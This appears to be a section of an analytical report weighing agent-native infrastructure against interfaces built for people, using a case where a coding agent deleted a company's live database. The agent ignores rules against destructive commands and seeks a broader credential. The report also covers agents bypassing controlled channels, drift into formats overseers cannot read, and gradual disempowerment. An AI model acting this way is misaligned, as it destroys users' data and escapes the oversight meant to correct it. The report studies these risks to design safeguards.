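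The delay would probably have helped more than the confirmation step, since an agent working through the dashboard could have clicked "confirm" and carried on. Crane would still have had two days to undo the deletion, and he noticed the loss almost immediately. A week later, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that API deletions now have the same 48-hour delay and explained why: "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." People don't always hesitate long enough either, as the case of the customer who lost a volume on 13 April shows.

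### The argument for caution

Crane told Leib that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop". The argument for caution turns this worry into a case against agent-native infrastructure. It has five premises:

1. Environments built for people limit agents' speed, scale and reach.
2. These limits prevent harm as well as useful work.
3. They will keep working as agents improve.
4. Agent-native infrastructure removes them.
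5. The safeguards built into that infrastructure don't make up for the loss.

If all five are true, building the infrastructure reduces human control.

Agents usually work more slowly on a screen than with commands, which is the best support for the claim that human environments limit them. It is doubtful that these environments also limit how much agents can do in total, because slowing each agent doesn't limit how many there are. A thousand copies that each take ten minutes to place an order can still place 6,000 orders an hour. Human environments often don't limit the range of things an agent can do either, and a human page may even widen it, because a logged-in agent can usually do everything the customer can.

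A limit can protect people even if nobody designed it to, as the effort of writing public comments does. But such obstacles may stop the wrong people. Chan and colleagues suggest that unreliable agents and weak oversight could deter ordinary users more than determined criminals. A rental firm can't use an agent that fails nine times out of ten, but a scammer can if repeated attempts take little effort. Web pages built for people also create risks, since they give attackers many places to hide text that misleads an agent. Chan and colleagues expect APIs designed for agents to reduce this danger but not remove it.

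Some limits on agents will last however capable agents become. A 48-hour wait will still take 48 hours, and a bank that requires a legal name will still require one. Limits that depend on agents being clumsy may not last. Screen agents have closed much of the performance gap, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, notes that capable agents increasingly defeat CAPTCHA-style tests. The assumption that such limits will last is the weakest premise in the argument for keeping agents on human pages. If the limits are disappearing anyway, keeping agents there only gives people time to build replacements, which is valuable if they use it.

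**Removing the limits.** PocketOS lost its data through a Railway API that lacked the dashboard's delay, but Railway had built that API for programmers' scripts, not for agents, so the case supports this premise less directly than it seems to. Railway's newer service for agents, which uses MCP, issues short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects an agent can reach. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that the service's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. Crane also objects that the service relies on the same permission system that failed him. Still, the designers of an agent interface choose which delays to leave out, and they can add new ones, such as the clearance periods that Reid and colleagues recommend before a deal between two companies' agents becomes final.

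Safeguards can fail. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During a negotiation that lasts several days, a manager corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit, and the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

Bad infrastructure can also be hard to replace. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange information about where to send internet traffic. It has no built-in way to check this information. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a version that allows such checks.

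The main objection is that environments built for people often provide little protection in the first place, for instance when someone gives an agent her password. A company can also repair its own service quickly, as Railway did. The claim that infrastructure is hard to change once built is therefore more plausible for protocols that thousands of organisations share than for one company's API.

The full argument fails because it treats skill-based obstacles and lasting rules alike. It does support the narrower conclusion that a company replacing a human interface should first look for the limits it imposes and rebuild the useful ones.

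### The argument for building

A request to delete a volume specifies both the operation and the volume. The service can therefore narrow the agent's permissions, attribute the request to an agent and its principal, log it, and hold it in a form that someone can reverse, all of which are harder with a series of mouse clicks. A token limited to the staging environment would have kept PocketOS's agent away from the live database.

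The service enforces these limits on its own computers, so they work even if the agent can't be trusted. Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own rules prohibited destructive commands, but the agent ran one anyway. Crane concluded that such instructions are only advice and that the API and the token system must enforce the limits. He wants a better API rather than a return to the dashboard, even though he lost his data through an API.

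Other parties can help with enforcement. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn people and agents not to deal with an agent that lacks certain safeguards, as browsers warn about sites without HTTPS. An agent that few others will deal with can do less damage, even if its developer hasn't fixed it.

Much of this argument is about what companies could do. Railway already had an undo period and, according to Abdelwahab, tokens limited to a single project or environment. Crane says every token had full access. Abdelwahab admits that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. On either account, PocketOS lacked the precise control that structured actions make possible.

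Records are also less useful when several companies are involved. Reid and colleagues point out that each company keeps its own log, and that investigators can't join the logs without a shared way to identify agents. Companies can sign their records, but a signature only commits a company to its version of events and doesn't prove that an action happened.

### Agents that return through the human entrance

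A more basic weakness in the argument for building agent infrastructure is that an agent refused at a shop's agent interface may come back through the page for people. Reid and colleagues note that nobody can force agents to disclose what they are, so an undeclared agent may use the human interface even when a separate one exists.

An agent channel can cover most agents and still miss most of those a site most wants to control, because agents that would break the rules have the most reason to avoid it. Suppose 1,000 agents use a ticket site and 20 of them would break its rules. If 950 agents use the channel, including only five of those 20, it covers 95% of all agents but only 25% of the potential rule-breakers. Stricter rules on the channel could make this worse by driving more of them away.

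Perplexity's Assistant is close to a real example because it shopped on Amazon despite Amazon's ban. But Amazon hadn't offered it a separate way to access the store, so the case doesn't show what agents do when they have one.

An agent can also change routes without intending to avoid a rule. Alier Forment and colleagues found that agents often go outside the tools they are given. PocketOS's agent looked for another credential when the first didn't work. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and found that agents can even create channels that nobody provided.

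A service can reduce the problem by applying the same limit to an action through every interface. Railway's dashboard and API now apply the same 48-hour delay, so an agent can't avoid it by switching between them. People and their scripts have to wait too, but for deletions this usually means only that Railway stores unwanted data for two more days.

Some rules can't work this way because they depend on who is acting. A site that sells one ticket per person has to detect whether two buyers are the same person, and a forum for humans has to distinguish them from agents. These sites need some form of identity check on the interface people use, which affects every visitor's privacy.

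### Conventions that people can't read

So far, the question has been whether someone can control one agent or one service. Large numbers of agents could cause problems even if each service has good safeguards.

Reid and colleagues describe a gradual "legibility collapse", in which agents that work together drift from ordinary language towards shorter formats that people can't interpret without special tools. This can happen even if the agents aren't hiding anything, because a shorter message uses fewer resources and, if it works, other agents may adopt it. On the open internet, nobody is responsible for keeping messages readable. The loss may go unnoticed until an auditor needs the record and can't understand it.

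Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, whom Reid and colleagues cite, argue that the shorthand and conventions that make coordination between agents efficient also make it harder to read. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a similar tension in research on agents that develop their own signals, which tend to favour compressed messages over ones that people could understand. Researchers have built methods for translating these signals without matched examples. The methods work better when the agents' task requires a wide range of meanings, but major difficulties remain.

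Agents in those experiments typically invent a code to complete a narrow game, whereas today's commercial agents start with human language. Evidence that they will abandon it is limited. Reid and colleagues point to the documentation for Claude Fable 5, which discusses hard-to-read reasoning after training for performance, but that concerns one model's reasoning, not a convention shared among agents.

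There is better evidence that agents are starting to build parts of their own environment. In AI Village, a long-running experiment by the organisation Sage, agents set up a public code repository where outside agents could find and contact them, and revised its conventions when something went wrong. Reid and colleagues also report work by the UK's AI Security Institute on tools offered through MCP, which found that signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Neither example shows that people can no longer read what agents produce, and Reid and colleagues say nobody has yet observed agents taking over their infrastructure at scale.

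Agent-native infrastructure could make it easier or harder for people to oversee agents. On a page built for people, at least some of the exchange has to be readable. A protocol between agents doesn't have to be, but its designers can require fixed fields and a plain-language explanation for the overseer. Reid and colleagues recommend this, but warn that the explanation may not match the agent's actual reasoning. A shop can check the explanation for a refund against the amount and the delivery date, but it may have little to check an explanation against after a long negotiation between two agents.

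### How separate agent markets should be

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) discuss what happens when agents trade with one another on a large scale. They classify agent economies by whether people design them or they emerge by themselves, and by their permeability, meaning how easily money and effects pass between them and the human economy. They expect current trends to produce a highly permeable economy that nobody designed.

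Permeability matters because trouble among agents can spread. Reid and colleagues describe a market with a few insurers and many shopping agents. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and the agents all switch to it. The surge in demand leads the insurer to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest, which does the same. Human customers often stay with an insurer because switching is a nuisance. Staying costs them money but also steadies the market, so the nuisance of switching is another latent constraint.

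The closest precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when US shares temporarily lost roughly $1 trillion in value. Automated trading contributed to it, although the programs weren't language models. Reid and colleagues recommend mandatory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, and automatic pauses when too many agents act alike. Delays give people time to intervene, but if every agent waits equally long, they may still all act at once. Staggered delays would probably work better.

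Tomašev and colleagues also consider giving each user's agents an equal amount of a special currency, so that they could bid for scarce resources without richer users automatically winning. If agents could spend this currency only on certain things, such as time on a shared computer, a faulty agent could waste its allowance but couldn't spend its owner's savings.

The more separate such a market is, the less useful it is, because an agent can't buy shoes with a currency that no shoe shop accepts. Separation is also hard to maintain, since people have an incentive to trade anything scarce. Players of online games have long sold virtual gold for real money, even where the game's owner forbids it. Full separation therefore suits experiments and the sharing of internal resources. For ordinary shopping, limits on how fast and how much agents can trade seem more practical.

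### Institutions that need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Governments depend on workers who pay taxes and soldiers who might refuse an order, and companies depend on staff who can resign and customers who can leave. If AI systems take over this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system rebels. These losses of influence could also reinforce one another, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to sway governments.

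Reid and colleagues mention the problem only briefly, but they explain why ordinary safeguards may miss it. Each decision to replace a person with an agent can look reasonable, and each agent can remain under control. Arrangements that leave people out may outcompete others because they are faster. Harms such as losing the dignity of work don't show up clearly in a company's risk assessment, so the market does little to prevent them.

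The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in an online discussion that this outcome is unlikely if AI systems reliably do what their users intend and cost no more than less reliable ones. People could then ask their own systems to warn them and protect their interests. Greenblatt worried more about a small group using AI to seize power. Kulveit answered this kind of objection in a 2025 essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, arguing that people often assume some other institution will solve the problem. For example, they may expect the state to correct the economy without asking why a state that no longer depended on its citizens would do so.

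Another objection is that people can keep power after their labour is no longer needed. Retired people don't work, but they vote, own property and have considerable influence in many democracies. However, they live in states that still depend on other people's work. Countries with large oil revenues may be a better comparison, because their governments need less tax from citizens. Many of these governments are unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway's is not. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change. But one country is weak evidence about how institutions would fare in a change that could affect all of them at once.

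The argument depends less on interfaces than it seems to, because a company that replaces a clerk with an agent needs one fewer clerk whether the agent clicks through the old screens or calls an API. Agent-native infrastructure mainly makes the replacement cheaper and therefore faster. Keeping agents on interfaces built for people would slow this somewhat, but it wouldn't restore anyone's bargaining power.

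A law requiring a person to approve certain decisions would address the concern more directly. But the person would need the time and authority to refuse, since people who approve nearly every request provide little control.

### Three policies

Companies and governments can keep agents on human interfaces, build separate channels for them, or set the rules according to the stakes of each action.

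| Policy | Main benefit | Main weakness | Effect on the PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interfaces only | Existing delays and confirmations still apply | Weakens as agents improve and leaves them with the user's full access | The dashboard's delay would have helped, but only if the agent couldn't reach the API |
| Separate channels | The service can identify, limit and shut out agents | Agents may avoid the channel | A narrow token would have protected the live data, unless the agent found a broader one |
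| Rules based on stakes | Dangerous actions have the same protection on every route | Someone has to judge the stakes, and small actions add up | A delay on every deletion would have allowed an undo |

Restricting agents to human interfaces is easiest for a site with no API, because nobody has to build anything. It is much harder for a company like Railway, whose customers depend on scripts that call its API. Railway would have to close the API to everyone or find a way to keep agents from using its tokens. The policy makes most sense as a temporary measure for services that haven't yet worked out which of their delays protect people.

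Separate channels work best where someone has authority over all the agents. A company can require its own agents to use one, and a marketplace can make using one a condition of membership. On the open internet, nobody can compel an agent to use one. Reid and colleagues compare this problem to the early difficulty of securing websites, which Let's Encrypt eased by issuing free certificates automatically. Agents have no equally trusted issuer of credentials. Reid and colleagues argue that identity systems and emergency stops are cheaper to build before large numbers of agents depend on something else. The history of the Border Gateway Protocol also suggests that early standards should be easy to replace.

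Under the third policy, agents can take cheap, reversible actions by any route, but costly or irreversible ones require a delay or a person's approval. A delay is worthwhile if

p × r × L > c,

where p is the chance that the action is a mistake, r is the chance that someone notices and reverses it in time, L is the loss this would prevent, and c is the cost of waiting. Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is a mistake that would cost $50,000, and customers catch 90% of such mistakes within 48 hours. The delay then saves an average of $45 per deletion, which is probably far more than two days of storage costs. The email with a restoration link matters too, because it raises r. For concert tickets that sell out in minutes, c may be the whole value of the purchase.

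This policy has the best support of the three, since it doesn't depend on detecting whether a person or an agent is acting. But stakes can be hard to judge from a command. The same API call can delete an empty test volume or the only copy of a company's records, and PocketOS's agent guessed wrong about which it was deleting. Railway avoided judging stakes by delaying every deletion. That works when waiting does little harm, but a bank can't hold every payment for two days.

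Stakes also depend on volume. One public comment or one change of insurer is harmless, but a million at once may not be, so a service needs limits on totals as well as on single actions. Limits per agent aren't enough, because one person can run many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 each, according to Reid and colleagues. To enforce a limit per person, the service must know which agents belong to whom, so even rules based on stakes will sometimes depend on agent IDs or another way to link agents to their principals.
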